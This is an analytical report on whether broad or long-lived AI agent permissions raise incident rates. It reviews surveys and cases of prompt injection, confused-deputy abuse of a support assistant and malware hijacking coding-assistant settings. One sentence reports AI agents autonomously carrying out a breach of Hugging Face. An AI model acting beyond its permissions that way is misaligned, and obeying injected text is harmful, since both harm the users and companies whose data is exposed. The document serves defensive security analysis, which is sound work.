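The sizes of the two groups can be estimated from the overall rate. Let *p* be the share of organisations with over-privileged AI. If everyone belongs to one of the two groups, their rates must average out to 59%:

76*p* + 17(1 − *p*) = 59

This gives *p* = 42/59, or about 71%. Of the 205 organisations, about 146 would be over-privileged and 59 would have least privilege. Allowing for rounding in the published percentages, the least-privilege group would have about 56 to 62 members. The estimate is close to the 70% who said their AI had more access than a person would, which supports the guess that Teleport used that question to form the groups.

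The 17% therefore represents only about ten organisations. If five more in that group had reported an incident, its rate would have been 25%, and the ratio would have fallen from 4.5 to 3.0.

| | Estimated organisations | With an incident | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged | 146 | 111 | 76% | 68% to 82% |
| Least privilege | 59 | 10 | 17% | 9% to 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.5 to 7.9, so the figure of 4.5 is imprecise. Chance alone is still very unlikely to explain the gap. These intervals are valid only if the respondents were a random sample of companies, which they probably were not.

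Suspected incidents don't explain the whole gap either. About 49 organisations (24%) only suspected an incident. Even if all of them were in the over-privileged group, the worst case for Teleport's finding, about 42% of that group would still have had confirmed incidents, 2.5 times the rate in the other group.

Static credentials, which stay valid for a long time, are the survey's closest measure of persistence, but the comparison based on them is weaker evidence. If the 67% of organisations that rely heavily on them are compared with everyone else, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap is about 6 to 34 points. The two rates also average 60%, not 59%, so Teleport may have left a few respondents out of this comparison.

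The survey also does not separate the effect of persistence from that of breadth. Teleport argues that static credentials help cause over-privileged AI. If so, many organisations had both problems, and some of the 20-point gap may come from broad permissions. To separate the two effects, Teleport would have to publish incident rates for all four combinations of broad or narrow access and high or low reliance on static credentials.

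### Other explanations for the gap

Organisations that give AI broad access may have more incidents simply because they use more AI. Even if every AI system had the same chance of causing an incident, whatever its permissions, an organisation with more systems would be more likely to have at least one incident. By the same calculation as before, the over-privileged group would need about 7.7 times as many systems per organisation to produce the whole gap. A difference that large is plausible between a bank that runs AI across its infrastructure and a retailer that is trying out a chat tool.

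Differences between industries can't explain the gap by themselves. If access made no difference within an industry, the rate in the least-privilege group would be an average of the industry rates, so it would be at least 36%, the lowest industry rate. The actual rate was 17%. Confidence can't be the only explanation either, because even the less confident organisations had a rate of 33%. This is the best argument for taking Teleport's result seriously, but the industry rates are uncertain because the sample of 205 is split across seven industries. The argument also doesn't rule out a combination of factors, or a factor Teleport didn't report, such as the number of AI systems.

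Teleport calls access the most predictive factor it found, ahead of industry, maturity and confidence, but it published only comparisons of one factor at a time. A regression that included all these factors and the number of AI systems would show how much of the gap remains between otherwise similar organisations.

Detection may also differ between the groups. An organisation that audits its AI systems is more likely to discover both excessive permissions and incidents, while one that never looks may report in good faith that it has neither. Poor monitoring seems to be common. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. The Alliance also found that more than two-thirds of organisations can't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, which makes it hard to tell whether an incident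 was AI-related.

The same person answered the questions about access and incidents, so one answer may have influenced the other. After an AI system deletes a database, its owner will probably conclude that it had too much access. The owner of a system with the same permissions that has caused no trouble may consider its access appropriate. Their answers would produce a gap even if the first owner was just unlucky.

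Incidents can also affect permissions, since many companies tighten them after an incident. If respondents reported past incidents but described their current permissions, the least-privilege group would include some organisations that had their incident under broader permissions and tightened them because of it. This would make the gap look smaller than it is. Hindsight biases the result in the opposite direction, and the survey gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

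Teleport is inconsistent about causes. Confident organisations had more than twice the incident rate of the others, but Teleport doesn't conclude that confidence causes incidents or settle on a mechanism. Its data on access are of the same kind, yet its chief executive concludes: "It's not the AI that's unsafe. It's the access we're giving it." Teleport sells a remedy for excessive access but not for confidence. The numbers may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to ask for the questionnaire and the underlying data before relying on them.

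### A survey that published its questions

1Password, which sells password and access management software, surveyed 1,000 employees at American companies with at least 250 staff in May and June 2026. Half worked in IT or security, and half were developers or engineers. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) gives the wording of several questions, so readers can see what respondents agreed to.

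Of all respondents, 27% said their company had experienced "a security incident or breach from overprivileged non-human identities", as did 33% of developers who use agents. Non-human identities include API keys and service accounts that have nothing to do with agents. Respondents also judged the cause themselves, and there is no matching figure for identities with narrow permissions. The results therefore can't show whether over-privileged agents have more incidents than others.

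Another question in the survey comes closer to measuring attacks. It asked developers whether an agent had ever taken an unintended action after following instructions embedded in untrusted content, and 47% said yes. Respondents may have counted harmless cases, such as an agent that followed the set-up instructions in a document it was only supposed to summarise. Atwell doesn't break the answers down by the agents' permissions.

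The survey also found that 40% of developers give agents access that continues after a task is done. 1Password could use the individual answers to compare how often these developers and the others reported that their agents followed untrusted instructions. The comparison would share many of the weaknesses of Teleport's, but it would concern attacks on agents and use a published question.

Short-lived credentials also have drawbacks. Respondents most often reported disruption from credential issues, such as expired or revoked credentials (38%). One network administrator described a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential without anyone knowing. If a survey counts these disruptions as incidents, companies with shorter-lived credentials could look less safe, even if attackers find them harder to exploit.

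### A study that could settle the matter

A better study would record permissions before any incident. Researchers could take them from system logs, as Arrakis and Nudge already do, instead of relying on managers' opinions. For each agent, they would record what it can reach, what it actually uses, how long its credentials last, which model it runs on and how much text from strangers it reads. They would then follow the agents for a year. Investigators who didn't know an agent's permissions would decide whether an incident had occurred and whether an attacker was involved.

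Companies that trim their agents' permissions would probably be more careful in other ways too, so comparing them with other companies might not isolate the effect of permissions. A company could solve this by randomising. It can rarely reduce permissions everywhere at once, so it could draw lots to decide which teams go first. It could also assign narrower permissions and shorter durations separately, to measure the effect of each and of both together.

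Such a study would have to be large, because serious incidents are presumably rare for any single agent. If 2% of agents had a serious incident each year and narrower permissions cut this to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if agents in the same company tend to have incidents together. Arrakis already has access to thousands of agents, so the number is attainable.

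Researchers could get results sooner by planting harmless test injections in the content that agents read. Logging attempts and admissions separately, as Zhang and colleagues did, could show whether narrow permissions only limit what agents can do or also make them harder to steer.

Researchers would still need records of real attacks, because planted tests don't show what attackers choose to do. Incident responders are one source that doesn't depend on managers' memories. For example, analysts at the security company Sophos (2026) investigate thousands of incidents a year. Case files cover only companies that had an incident, so researchers would have to match each company with a similar one that had none and compare the permissions their agents held before the incident.

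Insurers may be in an even better position to study how agents' permissions affect attacks. A cyber insurer can ask about access controls when a company applies for cover, and it later learns which customers make claims. The answers come before the incidents, and customers without claims provide a comparison group. Insurers would have to start asking specifically about agents' permissions and check the answers, since applicants have a reason to overstate how strict their controls are.

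## Documented cases of exploited agent permissions

Investigations of individual attacks can trace harm to a particular permission, which inventories and surveys rarely do. Some of these cases had real victims, but in others researchers attacked their own accounts or reported a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. Criminals have mostly stolen credentials, while researchers have mostly steered agents or found faults in the software around them. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack with no outsider directing them.

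### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses use it to track their dealings with customers, as The Record explains, and typically connect it to Salesforce, where they store customer records. Each connection relies on an OAuth grant, so Drift's systems held tokens that gave access to the data of hundreds of companies.

The attackers began with Salesloft's GitHub account, which the security firm Mandiant found they had access to from March to June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They downloaded code, added a guest user and looked around the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account and took customers' OAuth tokens from it. When Salesloft published these findings in September 2025, it did not explain how the attackers had entered the GitHub account,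 CyberScoop noted.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who investigated the thefts for Google, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The exports ran from 8 August until at least 18 August and included support cases, user records and sales opportunities. The attackers then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting such credentials was the attackers' main aim. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token.

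Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations the theft might have affected. As of September, 22 had confirmed an impact (The Hacker News, 2025). The number of companies that lost data probably lies between these figures, since the first counts possible exposure and the second counts public admissions.

The attackers also took tokens for Drift's email connection, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens gave access only to accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift, not to other mailboxes at the same company. The Salesforce tokens gave access to several kinds of record. A chat tool that follows up sales enquiries has no obvious need to export support cases in bulk, though some customers may have used Drift for support as well. Narrower scopes would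 have given the attackers fewer records to search for passwords, though they would not have prevented the theft of the tokens.

It is less clear that shorter-lived access would have helped. The attackers stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens. An access token may expire within hours, but a refresh token lets its holder get new ones without asking the user again. Drift also had to work whenever someone opened a chat, so its customers could not easily have limited its access to single tasks. An intruder who can read a company's stored tokens can also take new ones. Expiry would mainly have protected customers who had connected Drift and then stopped using it.

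How long other credentials stayed valid mattered more. In January 2026 the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and faced extortion demands from attackers who had reportedly used data from the Drift thefts. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), Cory Michal, head of security at the software company AppOmni, explains that revoking Drift's tokens closed the original route, but the attackers appeared to have found other credentials in the stolen records. Each of those works until the customer who owns it replaces it.

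The attackers did not have to mislead Drift's language model. An ordinary program holding the same tokens would have exposed its customers just as much, so the breach is evidence about the credentials that agents hold, not about how easily an attacker can steer agents.

### Tokens that outlived their purpose

Drift was one of several attacks on companies' Salesforce data between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Microsoft sorted them into three routes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026): phone calls that tricked employees into approving a malicious app, tokens stolen from software vendors, and guest access that companies had misconfigured. No route required a flaw in Salesforce. Because the requests came from an approved app or a real user, sign-in monitoring barely detected them. This makes long-lived tokens more dangerous, because a thief whose activity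 looks normal can keep using a token until it expires.

In the phone attacks, callers posed as IT support and persuaded employees to grant a new app access during the call, much as Hossen's hostile page got a browser agent to do. Revoking old grants would not have stopped this, because the attackers used a new one, but a rule about which apps employees may approve could have.

On 11 June 2026, attackers used an old credential to enter the internal systems of Klue, a market intelligence platform, and planted code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) recounts the investigation by Huntress, a security company that was one of the victims. Klue had created the credential for a prototype connection to another company's software and did not revoke it after abandoning the prototype. Klue's customers had connected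 it to Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack, SharePoint and several other services.

Klue removed the code and warned its customers on 13 June. Three days later, Huntress staff received emails demanding contact within 48 hours. The thieves had taken business contacts, price quotes and sales messages from Huntress, but no passwords or payment card data. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, names Tanium as another affected security company. Tanium had also been exposed through Drift.

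The Klue case shows most clearly why permissions should end when they are no longer needed. The abandoned prototype no longer needed its credential, so Klue could have revoked it without losing anything, which would have closed this route. Narrower access would also have helped. Klue could have barred the credential from changing the code on its servers, and customers could have granted Klue fewer scopes. Klue is not an AI agent in the sense of a model that chooses its own actions, but agents depend on the same kind of OAuth grants, and Arrakis found many idle agents whose credentials still worked.

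### Malware that targeted coding assistants

Developers build software from packages of reusable code that they download from public registries. On 11 May 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP published 84 malicious files across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a popular set of web development tools, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The same campaign compromised more than 170 packages in total that day. The malware, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, stole credentials from the machines that installed it and spread through the software supply chain.

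More waves followed. Hive Security, an independent blog, counts 323 compromised packages in the 19 May wave and 57 in the 3 June wave, which became known as Miasma. A roundup in SC Media, produced with OWASP, reports that attackers put back doors into 32 Red Hat packages and that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories.

The attackers particularly targeted AI coding assistants. Their malware added itself to Claude Code's start-up settings, so it ran again whenever a developer opened the project, even after the developer deleted the infected package. SC Media also lists Gemini CLI and Cursor as targets. A researcher quoted by VentureBeat said the attackers were interested in these assistants because they read a project's code, run commands and can reach the same secrets as the developer.

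The harness ran the planted command because it trusted the project's settings, even after they had changed, so here too the attackers did not need to steer the model. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in stored approvals, which can still match a command after the script it runs has changed. If the harness had prompted developers again whenever its start-up settings changed, they would have had a chance to notice the malware. With narrower credentials on the developer's machine, the malware would have had less to steal.

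Two companies have described in detail how the May attack affected them, though neither blames a coding assistant for letting the malware in. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices. The attackers reached some of the internal code repositories those employees could access and took a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used the credentials or accessed customer data.

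The limits on the two employees' access therefore seem to have contained the damage. But the repositories they could open also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which let a computer tell a genuine app from a fake. OpenAI decided to replace them all. Revoking the old macOS certificate immediately would have blocked new downloads and first launches of its existing apps, so OpenAI gave users until 12 June to update. In the meantime, it arranged to stop new apps signed with the old certificate from passing Apple's checks.

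The second company, Grafana Labs, makes monitoring software. The malware ran on its build machines on the evening of 11 May and leaked credentials. Grafana replaced the credentials it believed the attackers had obtained, but missed one. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) recounts that an attacker used that credential to copy all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, and that Grafana refused to pay. The copied material included private code and some business contacts. Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with the software Grafana delivers to users.

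If Grafana's overlooked credential had expired within a day, it would have stopped working before anyone is known to have misused it. According to Grafana's timeline, the malware first ran at 19:21 on 11 May, and the attacker made the first malicious change 60 hours later, at 07:21 on 14 May. The attacker began copying the repositories about six hours after that. An attacker who knew about the deadline might have moved faster. A short lifespan would also not have helped if the leaked secret was a master key that could issue new tokens, and Grafana doesn't say whether it was.

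Narrower permissions would also have helped, because one automated account should seldom need access to every repository a company owns. After the attack, Grafana audited 280 GitHub applications, removing permissions from them and deleting several. It also required each repository to use short-lived, finely scoped credentials before its developers could resume normal work.

### A steered agent with real victims

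Meta let an AI support assistant take Instagram users through account recovery. Willison (2026) reported in June that hackers had taken over high-profile accounts by asking the assistant to link them to a new email address. He doubted the story until he saw several sources verify it.

Willison thinks this barely counts as prompt injection, since the hackers hid nothing and simply asked the assistant to change the accounts. It is still a confused deputy attack, because the assistant used its own authority to make changes that the hackers had no right to make. A support assistant that could only explain the recovery process, or start a check that it could not skip, could not have changed the accounts for them. Limiting how long the permission lasted would have made no difference, because the hackers abused it in the kind of conversation the assistant needed it for. Even a permission issued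 for a single chat would have been active during the attack.

Public cases like this one are rare, but attempts to steer agents are not. In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. According to SC Media, the researchers found injected instructions ranging from pranks to attempts to manipulate search rankings or steal data. The number of malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though two points in time are too few to establish a trend.

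These figures count published hostile text, but they don't show whether an agent read it, obeyed it or had permissions that would have made obeying it harmful. An archive of web pages also leaves out private channels, such as email and support tickets, that an attacker can use to target a particular company. The study is good evidence that the hostile content in the exposure model exists, but it gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed. According to the article in SC Media, the field in general has a similar limitation, because the best-known cases are still researchers' demonstrations.

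### Demonstrations of steering

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that began with a GitHub issue, a public note in which anyone can report a problem with a project. The test user had public and private repositories and an agent connected to both through GitHub's MCP server. When the user asked the agent to look at the issues in a public repository, a malicious issue led it to read the private repositories too and publish details from them, including the user's salary.

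The agent's token covered all the user's repositories, although the task concerned only one. A token limited to the public repository would have left the agent with no secrets to publish, and Invariant recommended allowing an agent only one repository per session. Having the token expire when the task ended would not have helped, because the agent read the hostile text during the task. Shorter-lived approvals might have helped. The application asked before each tool call by default, but Invariant noted that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

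EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using whatever mail, files and chats its user can open. In June 2025 Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an employee an email that would later cause Copilot to leak data from its context, even if the employee clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had not affected any customers.

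EchoLeak would have been harder to prevent by cutting permissions without giving up part of the product, since people use Copilot because it can search everything they have. Restricting how permissions are combined would have been more practical. Copilot could have kept strangers' mail out of answers that draw on internal files, or lost the ability to send data to outside addresses, which is the part of the lethal trifecta that Willison usually recommends removing. Giving Copilot access for shorter periods would have helped little, because the attacker's email would still have been in the mailbox the next time the employee asked a question.

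Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, shops, books travel, sends email and makes payments for its users. Meta pays researchers who report flaws in it, and eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes five findings that the company has disclosed. One researcher earned $90,000 for a web page that imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked.

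Meta improved its detection in response and reports that its classifiers now catch the original attack and 100 variations. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and Nasr and colleagues' results give reason to be cautious about any defence tested on a fixed list of attacks. Meta also does not make clear which actions the agent took, so we cannot judge how much a narrower set of permissions would have helped.

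### Flaws in the software that enforces permissions

Limits on an agent's permissions work only if the software enforces them. In April 2026, Google published an advisory about Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. It received the maximum severity score of 10, which reflects how bad and how easy an attack could be, not how many have occurred. OSV's entry for the advisory, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two separate faults.

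In a mode that approves every action automatically, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the owner's list of allowed tools. An owner who had permitted a single harmless command had therefore permitted all of them, and hostile text could steer the agent into running any command. The agent was over-privileged even though the owner had followed the principle of least privilege. An inventory based on the owner's settings, or a survey that asked the owner, would have recorded narrow permissions.

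The other fault was that Gemini CLI, when run without a person present, automatically trusted the settings in whatever folder it was working on. Automated workflows often use it to review code submitted by strangers, who could therefore supply the settings too. Novee Security, one of the two companies that found the faults, wrote in a report quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that an attacker's commands would run on the host before the agent's sandbox had started. The model's resistance to prompt injection therefore made no difference to this attack.

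Google's fix makes the agent apply the owner's list and requires someone to mark a folder as trusted. Google warns that some workflows that relied on the old behaviour may fail silently until their owners adjust the list. The damage an attacker could have done before the fix would have depended on the credentials available to the workflow. A job that can only read code and post a comment would have exposed much less than one that can publish software.

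Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, had a similar problem. According to GCVE's *GHSA-xrxf-jgv3-qmrm* (2026), it loaded a project's own settings without asking the user, and those settings could contain commands that ran immediately. Anyone able to change a project could therefore run commands on the machine of a developer who opened it with Codex. The advisory lists version 0.23.0 as affected, but Expert Insights' *OpenAI Codex CLI Flaw Enabled Silent RCE Through Project Files* reports that this version contains the fix and that the security company Check Point confirmed the fix works.

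Both agents treated a folder's settings as approved because of where the settings were stored. Neither advisory reports a victim. But within weeks of the Gemini CLI advisory, the malware in the May attacks was planting itself in assistants' settings files, so criminals had evidently seen that they could exploit this kind of trust.

The security company BeyondTrust found a flaw in the cloud version of Codex that let an attacker obtain the GitHub token Codex uses to act for its user. The attacker could do this to several users of a shared repository. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* reports that OpenAI has fixed the problems. The flaw was an ordinary programming error in how Codex handled text from a request, so fewer permissions would not have removed it. But a token that covered a single repository and expired at the end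 of the task would have been much less useful to an attacker than one that covered everything the user could reach.

On 25 September, The Information reported a flaw in Meta's Muse agent that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, the private cloud computer on which Muse keeps that user's emails and files. Meta initially gave it the third-highest of five severity levels, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Sada El-Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* describes a September flaw that let malware already on a user's Mac take control of the agent. The two reports may describe the same flaw. Malware on a Mac can do plenty of harm by itself, but the agent also gave it a way into the accounts and payment methods that the user had connected, so a user who had connected fewer would have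 had less to lose.

The security company NebuSec later combined several flaws to take full control of a Muse user's virtual machine. The attack began when Muse exported a malicious web page as a document. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that NebuSec could read and alter the user's conversations and stored memories, and could reach login credentials that Meta had kept from the agent. It could also bypass Sentinel, the service that controls what Muse sends out. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published them, and there is no evidence that criminals used them.

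Meta designed Muse on the assumption that someone might hijack the agent, so it stored credentials separately. That separation failed once NebuSec's researchers controlled the whole machine. They stayed inside one user's machine and did not demonstrate a way into anyone else's. Shorter-lived credentials would have limited how long a thief could use them, but would not have protected the conversations Muse had already stored.

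The largest reward, $300,000, went to a researcher who had reached conversations and access tokens on test machines about four months before Muse's launch. Meta's software trusted requests marked as coming from inside its own system. This was safe until the company moved the system and added another layer, after which outside requests carried the same mark. Hardy's compiler failed in the same way, because its code stayed the same when its environment changed. Meta has not disclosed what the exposed tokens could do or whether it revoked them.

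### The cases side by side

The last two columns of the table give a judgement on whether each attack would have failed, or done less harm, if the agent or integration had had less access or kept it for less time.

| Case | Real victims | Access and how long it stood | What the attacker gained or could gain | With narrower access | With shorter access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Yes | Customers' Salesforce records and some mailboxes, from set-up until revocation | Customer data and further credentials | Less harm | Little change for active customers |
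| Klue, 2026 | Yes | Klue's internal systems, through a credential left from an abandoned prototype | Customers' tokens and sales data | Less harm | Route closed |
| OpenAI devices, 2026 | Yes | Repositories open to two employees, on a standing basis | Limited credential material | Less harm if the certificates had been elsewhere | Less time to use what was stolen |
| Grafana Labs, 2026 | Yes | All repositories, until someone found the missed credential | Private code and business contacts | Less harm | Probably prevented by expiry within 60 hours |
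| Meta's support assistant, 2026 | Yes | Power to change an account's email address, in every chat | Instagram accounts | Prevented | No change |
| GitHub issue, 2025 | No | All of a user's repositories, for as long as the token lasted | Private data | Prevented | No change, unless the user had to approve each action |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | No | Everything the user could open, on a standing basis | Data from mail, files and chats | Prevented by cutting outside mail or outbound links | Little change |
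| Gemini CLI, 2026 | None reported | Whatever the automated workflow could do, during each run | Control of the host machine | Less harm, if the software had enforced it | Less harm from stolen credentials |
| Codex CLI, 2025 | None reported | The developer's own access, whenever Codex opened the project | Commands on the developer's machine | Less harm | Less harm if trust had ended when the settings changed |
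| Codex cloud | No | The user's GitHub token | The token | Less harm | Less harm |
| Muse takeover by NebuSec, 2026 | No | One user's conversations, memories and connected accounts, on a standing basis | All of these | Less harm | Less harm from stolen credentials |

These judgements assume that an attacker who lost one route would have given up, which more detail about the cases could not establish. The people who broke into Klue might have looked for another credential, and the hackers who wanted Instagram accounts could have gone back to phoning employees.

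These documented cases are also a poor sample of attacks. Extortionists contact their victims to demand payment, which is how Huntress learned that its data had been taken. Someone who steers a mail assistant into forwarding a few messages has good reason to stay hidden, and the assistant may seem to the victim to be working normally. Real steering cases may therefore be nearly absent from the record because such attacks are rare, or because few people detect them.

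Researchers' demonstrations are selected differently, because a flaw in a famous product with access to private data earns attention and sometimes a large reward, while a flaw in an agent that can only check the weather earns neither. Even for a single product, many findings are not publicly described. Meta's reward programme has accepted 64 findings as valid, and eWEEK describes five of them.

The main limitation of these cases is that researchers can't learn anything from the share that involved broad permissions without knowing the share among agents that nobody exploited. Most of the cases involve broad permissions, but most agents may have them too. If 90% of agents did, and breadth had no effect on the chance of an attack, there would still be about a 31% chance (0.9 to the power of 11) that eleven randomly chosen cases would all involve broad permissions. Teleport's survey, despite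 its faults, did have a comparison group.

In some of the cases, the same attackers did damage within the limits of their access but none beyond them. In the Drift breach, the attackers could read only the mailboxes that customers had connected. At OpenAI, the attackers reached only repositories that the two employees could open. In the Muse takeover, the researchers got no further than one user's machine. These cases are evidence that permissions limit how far an attack reaches, but not that broader permissions make an agent quicker to obey hostile text. In none of them was the same hostile text tried on two similar agents, one with broad permissions and one with narrow ones.

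Criminals found and used forgotten credentials at both Klue and Grafana, so the risk from such credentials is more than theoretical. These cases don't yet show the same for leftover approvals, the "always allow" grants that Zhang and colleagues studied. Invariant warned about them, but no attacker in these cases harmed a real victim by getting an agent to use an approval that the user had given for an earlier task.
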